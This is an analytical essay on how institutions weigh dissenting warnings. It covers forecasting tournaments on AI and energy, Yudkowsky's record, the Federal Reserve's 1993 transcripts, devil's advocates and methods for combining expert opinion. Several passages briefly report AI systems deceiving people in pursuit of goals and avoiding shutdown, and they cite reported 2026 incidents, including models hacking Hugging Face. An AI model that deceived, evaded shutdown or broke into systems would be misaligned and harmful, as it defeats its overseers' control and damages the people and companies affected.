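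The experts did worse on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The energy and AI experts were mostly different people, but both groups expected more change than the superforecasters did. A group that always expects rapid change will seem to have good judgment about AI and poor judgment about hydrogen, much as Denrell and Fang's bold forecasters owed some of their successes to boldness.

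Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

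The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This undercuts the argument that we should side with the sceptics because they are better forecasters, but it doesn't support the worried either. The test is also limited. Predicting that nothing would change scored well on these questions, so we can't learn much from them about who would notice an approaching break with the past.

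### Forecasts and events in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

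In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. The definitions and many of the people differ, so the two sets of dates aren't strictly comparable. A repeated question gives better evidence that the superforecasters have changed their views. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters had been too cautious about AI progress and, to their credit, were correcting themselves.

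Forecasters may still be too cautious. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert and superforecaster expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase forecast for eight months happened in under three weeks. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos's result.

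The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad looks even worse now that AI is solving important open problems in mathematics. This doesn't rule out 2050 for the institute's demanding version of AGI, which has to be good at almost everything office workers do. But forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress, which is a reason for caution about relying on that date.

Despite faster progress, the boldest forecasters have not been right throughout. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. According to FutureSearch's *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), both moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group of researchers, made its dates slightly earlier. Good forecasters should revise in both directions as evidence arrives, but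 these revisions are also a reason not to build plans around any one date.

AI has caught up with human forecasters. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew this claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), though by then he was working with a company that makes AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every bot.

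In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says researchers now need to learn how this success declines on less conventional questions. The same doubt applies to superforecasters, who earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two. Nobody has tested the skill needed to make estimates for 2100.

### Yudkowsky's record

Many people who worry about AI rely partly on the judgment of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose past predictions were reviewed in 2022 by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the danger longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But he also found that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. As a young man, Yudkowsky had thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-sized machines, was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Later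 he was very confident that AI would leap suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability, though in Garfinkel's view the arguments for this had large gaps at the time. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

Garfinkel described his examples of Yudkowsky's misses as cherry-picked, and he later wrote that he should have explained how he chose them and might drop one. They leave Yudkowsky's record incomplete, as a list of only his hits would. His hits include some important ones. He took powerful AI seriously when Aaronson's colleagues thought that was comically premature, and he expected AI systems to deceive people in pursuit of their goals.

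Some defenders compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few teenagers decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then devote their careers to stopping it, and that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. That resemblance does make the miss more relevant than an ordinary youthful mistake, but it is still one prediction, made before Yudkowsky had worked out most of his arguments about AI.

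Another AI safety researcher objected to the whole method. He argued that original thinkers will make some bad predictions, while people with clean records have often avoided saying anything bold. If everyone gives more weight to the cautious people, who are often repeating the views of others, the original thinkers get overlooked. This is the same problem as in the information cascade, where the later economists' verdicts added nothing to the first two.

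Garfinkel replied that original thinkers are not always reliable judges of probability. The first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because he tends to believe things before the evidence supports them, and he may then become attached to the idea. The two men were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to study an argument he thinks important, even if it sounds absurd. But a listener deciding between 5% and 99% needs a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, and Yudkowsky's record is a poor reason to accept his.

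### From progress to danger

People who expected fast AI progress have scored better than people who didn't, but this supports only part of the case for danger. It mainly weakens the argument that powerful AI is too far off to worry about. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' original figure. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived, which scores on mathematics tests don't directly measure. Similarly, the sceptics in the 2023 project expected powerful AI this century but thought it would take centuries more to displace people.

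Sceptics aren't the only forecasters with good records. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a site with a strong record, put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%. Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such things. Within the tournament, the participants who best guessed other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The institute is testing whether people with this skill also forecast more accurately over long periods, but they may only be good at guessing what a typical participant thinks.

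Waiting until 2100 won't settle which forecasters were right, because humanity's survival would be only weak evidence. The superforecasters of 2022 gave survival a 99.6% chance and the experts gave it 97%, so it would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. Even between the sceptics and the worriers of 2023, survival would favor the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

We could learn more from the questions that come due in 2030, especially those about what AI systems do when people try to control them. The sceptics of 2023 gave only a 1% chance that evaluators would find models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The incidents that Mills reported in 2026, including the hack of Hugging Face, are closer to that finding than a forecast of 1% would lead us to expect, though they fall short of it because breaking into a company is easier than surviving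 independently of one's developers. The sceptics said that the full finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1%.

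## What the cases share and where they differ

Eight warnings, one of which proved wrong and one of which nobody can judge yet, compare as follows.

| Who warned | Standing | How specific the claim was | How others set it aside | Did anyone answer the argument? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooksley Born, 1998 | Head of a federal regulator | Broad: a large, opaque market with no overall watchdog | Three other regulators disputed her authority | Only in part | AIG's swaps made the 2008 crisis worse |
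| Dean Baker, 2002 | Think-tank economist | House prices too high compared with rents | Some specialists defended the prices, and most declined to judge | Yes, with rival models | Prices fell by about 30% |
| Claudio Borio and William White, 2003 | Senior economists at the BIS | Signs of a dangerous credit boom, no date | Central bankers rejected the remedy | The remedy, yes; the danger, hardly | The boom ended in a crisis |
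| Raghuram Rajan, 2005 | Chief economist of the IMF | A detailed mechanism, no date | Critics called him nostalgic and a Luddite | Partly, by Donald Kohn | The crisis closely resembled his mechanism |
| Joshua Gallin, 2005 | Federal Reserve staff economist | Houses up to 20% overvalued | The committee preferred calmer briefings | Yes | Prices fell by about 30% |
| Susan Bies, 2005–06 | Federal Reserve governor | Investors were buying mortgage risks they might not understand | The meetings moved on | Hardly | Those investments set off a panic |
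| Steve Keen, 2008 | Academic economist in Australia | Australian house prices to fall by up to 40% | A bank economist bet against him | The bet settled it | Prices rose to a new high |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, from about 2000 | Self-taught writer | Extinction through superhuman AI, no date | Computer scientists thought it premature | Little at first, in detail later | Not yet known |

Five of the eight warnings came from people inside official institutions, so a lack of rank can't be the general explanation. The kind of claim may have mattered more. Gallin and Baker argued about house prices, which economists already measured, and other economists replied with measurements. Born and Bies asked who would bear the losses if things went wrong, which nobody had a good figure for, and their questions went largely unanswered. Eight well-documented cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern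 fits what the IMF's evaluators found in Britain, where staff calculated what a fall in house prices would do to spending but not what it would do to banks.

Keen had a worked-out theory of debt, as did several people who were right about America, and he looks much like Baker in every column of the table except the last. The reasons an institution ignored a warning are therefore poor evidence that the warning was true.

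### Which explanations have evidence

The shared-frame explanation has the best support. In June 2005 the Federal Reserve's committee departed from its routines, heard five briefings on housing and still came away reassured. IMF staff gave much the same messages in private as in public, as we would expect if they believed them. The evidence from Jackson Hole is weaker, because Kohn could have given the same reasons without any attachment to Greenspan's doctrine. In the AI dispute, sceptics and worried people also reason from different frames, and nobody has shown which frame is misleading.

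Good evidence supports routine as an explanation at the Federal Reserve, where nobody had the job of answering Bies or keeping Long-Term Capital Management on the agenda between meetings. Some evidence also supports it at the IMF, where reviewers saw drafts too late to change them. Routine doesn't explain Born's case, in which the CFTC followed the normal procedure for examining a market and other regulators asked Congress to stop it. That was a fight over jurisdiction, and the officials put their side in writing. Jurisdiction is a plausible explanation in other cases. For instance, the committee that discussed house prices did not write the rules for mortgage lenders, which may have made it easier to leave the problem to somebody else.

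Javdani and Chang's experiment with false names suggests that status affects how people judge arguments, but the average effect was modest. A status explanation fits Yudkowsky's early reception better than Rajan's. Even in Yudkowsky's case, the effects of status and evidence are hard to separate. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction six months after ChatGPT appeared, so researchers who changed their minds around then may have been responding to the signatures or to the technology.

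Self-interest is the first explanation people give for why experts discount warnings, but the evidence for it is mixed. Richard Bowen's bank was making money from the loans he complained about. But Cheng and colleagues' study of mortgage managers counts against the idea that most of them saw the crash coming and kept quiet for the pay. In the AI debate, each side can plausibly attribute the other's views to self-interest.

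Fear for one's career is harder to assess, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence of what they would have said. IMF staff told the evaluators that strong dissent could ruin a career, but they said this after a public failure. The best evidence on whether an audience makes people more cautious comes from an accident at the Federal Reserve.

### The 1993 transcripts

Federal Reserve staff had taped the policy committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. He had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts and later extended the policy to future meetings.

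The disclosure surprised most members, so researchers can compare how the same people spoke when they thought their discussions were private and when they knew that outsiders would read every word. This is a natural experiment, because researchers did not arrange the change themselves.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, coded what members said about Greenspan's proposed interest rate at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of formal votes. (The article originally gave 28% for spoken disagreement, which Meade later corrected.) Members may have thought that many public dissents would weaken the institution. At the Bank of England, where the custom is different, members dissented in about 17% of votes.

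*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses these data to compare the two periods, and reports that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan once they expected publication. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the counts for voting members, excluding 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
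| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan's proposed rate | 48 | 27 |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 |
| of which by regional bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

The fall was steeper among governors (71%) than among presidents (29%). Swank and colleagues suspect that the governors, who all worked in Washington, had moved the argument to informal meetings beforehand. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Board in 1996, described the Monday session before each policy meeting as a much truer exchange of ideas than the meeting itself. The regional presidents did not attend. If Swank and colleagues are right, publication may have hidden disagreement more than reduced it, and the presidents lost the chance to hear it. But Meyer joined too late to compare the periods before and after publication, so his account shows only that such sessions took place.

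Other things changed around 1993, including the economy and the kind of people President Clinton appointed as governors, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, while outsiders already have an opinion of someone with twenty years at the Federal Reserve. If members were worried about how they would look, publication should have changed newcomers' behavior more than veterans'.

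The researchers followed the 19 people who were serving in late 1993 and compared members whose experience differed by 20 years. They express the extra change among newcomers as a share of the average level before 1993. In the prepared discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of figures rose by an extra 48%. In the less scripted debate on interest rates, the number of questions they asked fell by an extra 52% and their separate remarks by 34%. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, almost none of the differences between newcomers and veterans were statistically significant. But newcomers' extra use of figures in the prepared discussion was about as large in this test as in the original, so that result is less secure.

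The effect on dissent was much smaller. The newcomers' probability of going along with Greenspan, estimated from the subjects members talked about, rose by an extra 3.5%. When Hansen and colleagues used the direct record of who had disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans could not be distinguished from chance. They also found that other members, Greenspan above all, took up the newcomers' subjects more after 1993, so they think better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But a newcomer who correctly guessed what everyone was about to discuss would also score well on that measure.

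Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse decisions. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses a model of 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Publication reduced disagreement with the chairman by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among presidents, but recommendations improved overall because members suppressed their personal leanings toward high or low interest rates. Recommendations improved in recessions but were better in booms when meetings were private, which is troubling because the warnings of 2005 were about a boom. The study evaluates only advice on interest rates, so it offers little evidence about how the committee would have treated a warning about mortgage securities.

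Dissenters can also lose influence within their own committee. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, coded 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990, when members thought nobody outside would read their words. Decisions followed the chairman's preference almost one for one, and members who cast a dissenting vote had significantly less influence at later meetings. The researchers interpret this as punishment, but some of the loss could have a more innocent cause, since a member whose views are moving away from the majority's will both dissent more and get his way less.

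Publication did not end dissent. Lacker (2024) notes in *Governance and Diversity* that governors' dissents virtually disappeared in the late 1990s, but regional presidents dissented frequently again during and after the 2007–09 recession, under the same publication rule. In July 2026, Minneapolis Fed president Kashkari voted for a higher interest rate and explained why that same week in his *Statement on My FOMC Dissent* (2026).

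These studies show that concern for their careers influenced committee members, but not that it silenced warnings about the 2008 crisis. Bies, Olson and Guynn all spoke up in 2005 knowing that their words would become public, and most of those who gave no warning seem not to have been worried. The disagreements that researchers counted were mostly about small changes in interest rates, and a member who would give way on a quarter of a percentage point might still insist on discussing a possible collapse.

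### Appointed dissenters

An institution that hears too little dissent could appoint a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the group's preferred choice, whatever he thinks of it himself. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as having a person who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that appeared to come from other people but that the experimenters had written. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups a third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both versions. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case,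 those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with more support for their existing view, while those who had faced sincere dissent thought more broadly.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate would be as effective as a real dissenter if participants knew what he believed. It compared a real dissenter with three advocates. Participants knew that one advocate believed what he was arguing, knew that another believed the opposite, and did not know what the third believed. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The real dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the advocates, even the one who agreed with his assigned position.

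Part of this difference could be sensible. An objection from an advocate who would argue against any proposal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so listeners learn nothing from the fact that he objects, while a sincere objection suggests that somebody has found a problem. But the words were the same in the first experiment, so people judging only the argument should have found them equally useful.

The experiments measured how people thought about a problem in a laboratory, not whether institutions made fewer mistakes. They still suggest caution about using a procedure in place of a person who is worried. At the Federal Reserve's housing session, Glenn Rudebusch took no side when he explained the case for responding to bubbles, and members could treat it as one option among several.

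A more demanding exercise may work better than a ten-minute debate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interviewee describes an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a share to buy, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then have to defend it. This is only an anecdote about one firm.

### How AI differs from finance

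A central banker who hears a warning about a banking crisis can start from a base rate of 4 to 5% a year. No AI catastrophe has happened, so anyone who hears a warning about one has to choose a starting probability by judgment, and that choice can matter more than the warning. For example, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 6 should raise the sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project from 0.12% to about 0.7%, and the worried group's from 20% to 60%. The ratio of 6 is also a guess, because there are no past AI disasters from which to calculate it.

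This difference is a reason to give less weight to any one dissenter's estimate, whether Yampolskiy's 99% or LeCun's near-zero, but it weakens the majority's estimate just as much. When nobody has a relevant track record, an official has more reason than usual to examine the arguments.

The warnings also come from different people. Before 2008, the people who built mortgage securities mostly trusted them, whereas many of the people who warn about AI are building it. Some of their warnings deserve more weight for that reason. An employee who tells outsiders that her company's models are unsafe has seen models that outsiders have not. She may also be risking her job and the value of her shares, so she would be less likely to say it if she thought the models were safe. A chief executive's warning deserves little extra weight, because it may also serve his company's interests.

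A sceptic on an AI company's staff also deserves a careful hearing. She has seen the same models as her colleagues and reached a conclusion they may not welcome, though nobody has measured whether people at AI companies suffer for that kind of dissent.

In finance, people broadly agreed on who the experts were, even when the experts were wrong. On AI risk, machine learning researchers, safety researchers and professional forecasters each have some claim to expertise that the others lack. The objection that most experts disagree with a dissenter is therefore weaker than it would be in chemistry, and dissent deserves somewhat more weight. The increase should be modest, because disagreement about who is an expert also makes it easier for a crank to pose as one.

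Financial overseers also get a chance to correct their mistakes. The Federal Reserve's committee changed its thinking during the crisis, and the IMF started testing rich countries for vulnerability afterwards. Nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. By Price's rule, we can safely ignore such a harm only if it is extremely improbable, so irreversibility is a reason to give dissent more weight when deciding what to do, though it doesn't make the dissenter more likely to be right.

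Some precautions are also hard to reverse. A regulator who makes banks hold too much capital can relax the rule the next year, but a long halt to AI research could delay medicines that sick people need now. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for steps a government can undo, such as inspecting models before release, than for permanent bans.

Many AI failures allow a second try. After the hack of Hugging Face, people could investigate what the models had done and improve the safeguards. The Federal Reserve had a similar opportunity after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, but its policy committee soon dropped the subject.

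## Tests for telling sound dissent from noise

An official willing to hear dissent still has to decide which dissenters to take seriously, and she usually can't check their arguments herself. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice in that position could have good reason to trust one expert over another. Later writers have tried to score warnings, and to learn more from a group's opinions than they could from a vote.

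### What a novice can check

The philosopher Goldman lists five sources of evidence about experts: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with them, third parties' assessments of their competence (including their degrees), their interests and biases, and their past successes.

Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments, because only another expert can check much of what an expert claims. But if one expert answers every point her rival makes and he never answers hers, she probably knows more than he does, even though the novice can't tell whether her answers are right. Goldman thinks this sign is far from conclusive. Quick, smooth replies are even weaker evidence, because a lawyer can coach a witness to give them.

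The number of experts on each side can mislead too. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence for his opinion, whether he has one follower or a thousand. A follower who adopts only 40% of the guru's opinions also adds none if he is as likely to adopt the wrong ones as the right ones. A second expert adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong, perhaps because she ran her own experiment or looked for faults in his reasoning and found none. A few such experts can outweigh many followers. Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

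Experts' interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to win funding, because a novice can't correct for those by asking more people in the field.

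Goldman thinks past successes may be the best evidence of expertise. Non-experts can often judge them, because many claims become easy to check with time. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such claims right must know something about the subject. Luck is an unlikely explanation when a question has thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient.

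The answer to "will there be a banking crisis this year?" is yes only about once in 20 to 25 years, so the best evidence is scarcest for the kind of disaster that warnings are usually about. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably give them a better justified opinion.

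### Judging the warner and the critics

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy tried to separate sound warnings from noise in *Warnings* (2017). They call a person whose correct warning went unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke claims in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that Cassandras have enough in common for us to tell them in advance from people who spread baseless fear.

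The method is a checklist called the Cassandra coefficient, with four parts covering the warning, the decision-makers, the warner and the critics. According to IBM's security blog, the user scores 24 factors across these parts as high, medium, low or absent. Clarke told Big Think that the warner matters most. A good warner is a recognised expert who works from data and has typically never predicted a disaster before. Clarke also asks whether the critics dispute the data or reject the warning out of hand. According to *Why we should welcome warnings* in MIT News, he has noticed that sound warners give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong.

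The questions about data and critics are the most useful part of the checklist, because they concern the argument. Other parts treat signs that people will ignore a warning as signs that it is true. A decision-maker with an agenda is more likely to ignore a warning, but her agenda doesn't make the warning any truer. The rule about never having predicted a disaster screens out people who warn every year, but it also counts against someone who has already been right once, and a crank making his first prediction passes it.

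The investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor tried the checklist on one of the book's cases. Harry Markopolos had gone to the SEC six times with evidence that the financier Bernie Madoff was running a fraud. The blogger scored the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, and concluded that he would have given the warnings fairly low priority. He admits that Clarke and Eddy might have scored the case differently, and a checklist is of little use if careful readers get different answers from it.

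He also points out that thousands of people as competent as the person in the book who correctly warned about Citigroup constantly warn that something is wrong with some company. He ignores most of them, because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. Clarke and Eddy selected their cases by outcome, starting mainly with warnings that had come true and giving little space to failed ones, such as the famines predicted for the 1970s.

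The blogger thought the book's chapter on AI presented Eliezer Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well. But the chapter says nearly every expert expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities, within seventy years, whereas the blogger says fewer than half do. A novice would have trouble noticing this kind of mistake, which makes a minority view look like a consensus.

### Asking people what others will say

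Counting votes wastes knowledge that only a few people have. If you ask Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes, because it is a large, famous city there. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg are outvoted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking people how many others will say yes, then choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

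To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes given that it isn't. Suppose also that everyone knows these two figures and starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely. Each person then treats their own hunch as evidence.

Suppose people start out thinking Philadelphia is as likely as not to be the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect 90% of people to say yes if it is and 60% if it isn't. Someone whose hunch is yes then gives it a 60% chance of being the capital (90/150) and predicts that 78% of people will say yes (60% of 90 plus 40% of 60). Someone whose hunch is no gives it a 20% chance (10/50) and predicts 66%. Of 100 people, 60 predict 78% and 40 predict 66%, for an average of about 73%. Only 60% say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular, meaning that more people choose it than the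 group predicted.

In tests on 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The results for art prices are the most relevant to warnings. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. A vote among economists on whether a crisis is coming would likewise count their shared knowledge that crises are rare once for each economist. With the new method, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

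The method can still fail when people don't know how common a mistaken belief is. Suppose 6 people in 100 think NASA faked the Moon landings, and they correctly guess that 6% agree with them. If the other 94 guess 3%, the average guess is about 3.2%. Actual support is higher than that, so the hoax becomes the surprisingly popular answer. People could also cheat by giving a falsely low prediction for the answer they favor, though Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honesty. If nobody in the group has the important evidence, combining their answers won't supply it.

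In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. If the sceptics had guessed correctly, the worried side's error would have counted against it under this method. But the tournament's experts were an unusual sample, so the result would be weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

### What twenty agreeing experts are worth

Suppose 20 economists forecast house prices, and each forecast has an average squared error of 100. Half of this error comes from data and models that they all share, and half is each economist's own. When we average the 20 forecasts, the individual errors mostly cancel and their contribution falls from 50 to 2.5, but the shared 50 remains, for a total of 52.5. Averaging the forecasts of just two equally accurate economists who shared no data or models would do slightly better, with a squared error of 50.

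Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed the general case in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If the errors of each pair of experts in a group of J have correlation ρ, the group provides as much information as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts. For 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9 independent experts.

| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 1,000 experts |
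|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated in practice. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a survey of professional forecasters that has run in the United States since 1968 and found that errors correlate at about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. By the formula, the survey's 40 or so members are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.6 on inflation. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five or ten forecasters.

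Forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction without copying each other, as when a pandemic shuts down the economy and makes everyone's growth forecast too high. But whatever the cause, their agreement gives no protection against a mistake they all make.

The formula also shows how much weight a dissenter should get. If a 21st economist is as accurate as the others but has independent errors, the best forecast gives her view about 34% of the weight, compared with about 5% in a simple average. If her typical error is three times as large as theirs, her share falls to about 6%. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a similar result from Hogarth, that adding people who think differently can help a group more than adding the most accurate individuals. A committee therefore has a reason to invite someone who uses other methods, but only if she is reasonably good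 at them.

### Six questions

These proposals suggest six questions to ask about any warning, or about a reassurance.

1. Does the person explain, step by step, how the harm would come about (or why it wouldn't)?
2. Does the person claim anything that could turn out to be false, preferably soon?
3. What does the person's full track record look like, including the misses?
4. Did the person reach this view independently, and would different facts have led to a different view?
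5. What does the person gain if others believe the claim, and what has it cost to make it?
6. Have critics answered the argument, or have they only described the person who made it?

The list omits credentials, although Goldman and Clarke both use them. Credentials help in deciding whom to hear at all, but Goldman notes that a degree partly certifies that its holder accepts the methods and facts the field's authorities think fundamental. When a warning challenges those methods, preferring the person with better credentials partly counts the consensus twice.

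### Four warnings before 2008

The table applies the questions to four people, using what listeners could have known when each of them spoke.

| Question | Born, 1998 | Bies, 2005 | Rajan, 2005 | Schiff, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partial: a failure in an opaque market spreads | Partial: lenders sell their loans, so nobody checks them | Full: fund managers' pay rewards hidden risk | Full: Americans borrow too much abroad and the dollar collapses |
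| Claim that could fail | No forecast, but a gap in oversight | No forecast, but a question with an answer | Partly: no date, but regulators could look for the risks | Yes: the dollar would collapse |
| Full track record | Too little to score | Too little to score | Too little to score | Hard to collect |
| Independence | Good: her agency's own review | Good: figures on new loans | Good: his own analysis of pay and bank earnings | Partial: the IMF had the same fear about the dollar |
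| Costs and interests | Mixed: her agency might gain power | Good: she criticised bank supervisors, including her own institution's | Good: nothing to sell, and an unsympathetic audience | Poor: a stockbroker telling people what to buy |
| Critics' answers | Partial: little on systemic risk | Hardly any | Partial: Kohn answered, Summers mostly didn't | Partial: economists disputed the danger of foreign borrowing |

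Rajan does best. Even listeners who disagreed with his theory had good reason to ask which firms were selling guarantees against default. Born and Bies do fairly well as people asking for an inquiry, but the second and third questions hardly apply to them because neither made a forecast. In Born's case, some evidence arrived within months, when Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, but Congress still stopped her agency from making new rules.

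The questions work badly on Schiff. Anyone who counted good answers would rank him above Bies on the first two, because he had a complete theory and made claims that could be proved wrong. He had investments to sell, which counts against him, but the same is true of every stockbroker, including those who are right. Even checking his predictions would have misled people for a while. The dollar mostly fell from 2002 to early 2008, so someone checking that spring would have found his record on it improving, but it rose in the panic a few months later.

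Schiff claimed that Americans were borrowing too much and that the dollar would collapse. The first claim was much better than the second. By judging them separately, listeners could have seen that the first did not depend on the second, although they still couldn't have known in 2006 that the dollar would rise.

The questions fail even more clearly with Steve Keen. He had a detailed theory of debt, predicted a specific fall in Australian house prices, worked outside the mainstream and risked public embarrassment on a bet. He would have scored higher than Born, Bies or Rajan, but he was wrong. A good score is therefore a reason to examine a warning, but it isn't enough to justify believing it outright.

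The table also makes the method look better than it is, because three of its four warners are famous for having been right, and it is hard to score them without thinking about 2008. A fairer test would be to collect every warning an institution received in a given year, have people who don't know the outcomes score them, and then compare the scores with what happened.

### An alarmed and a sceptical position on AI

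Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology that people will adopt slowly and keep under control.

Both pairs explain a mechanism, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a calm period before disaster, so calm can't count against them. Their best checkable claim, that AI systems would deceive people in pursuit of goals, has held up well, but it covers only the early part of their argument. It would help if they said in advance which results from stronger models would make them less worried. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep a misbehaving AI away from important work. If AI companies go on giving more responsibility to models that have caused incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face, that claim will have failed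 where it matters most.

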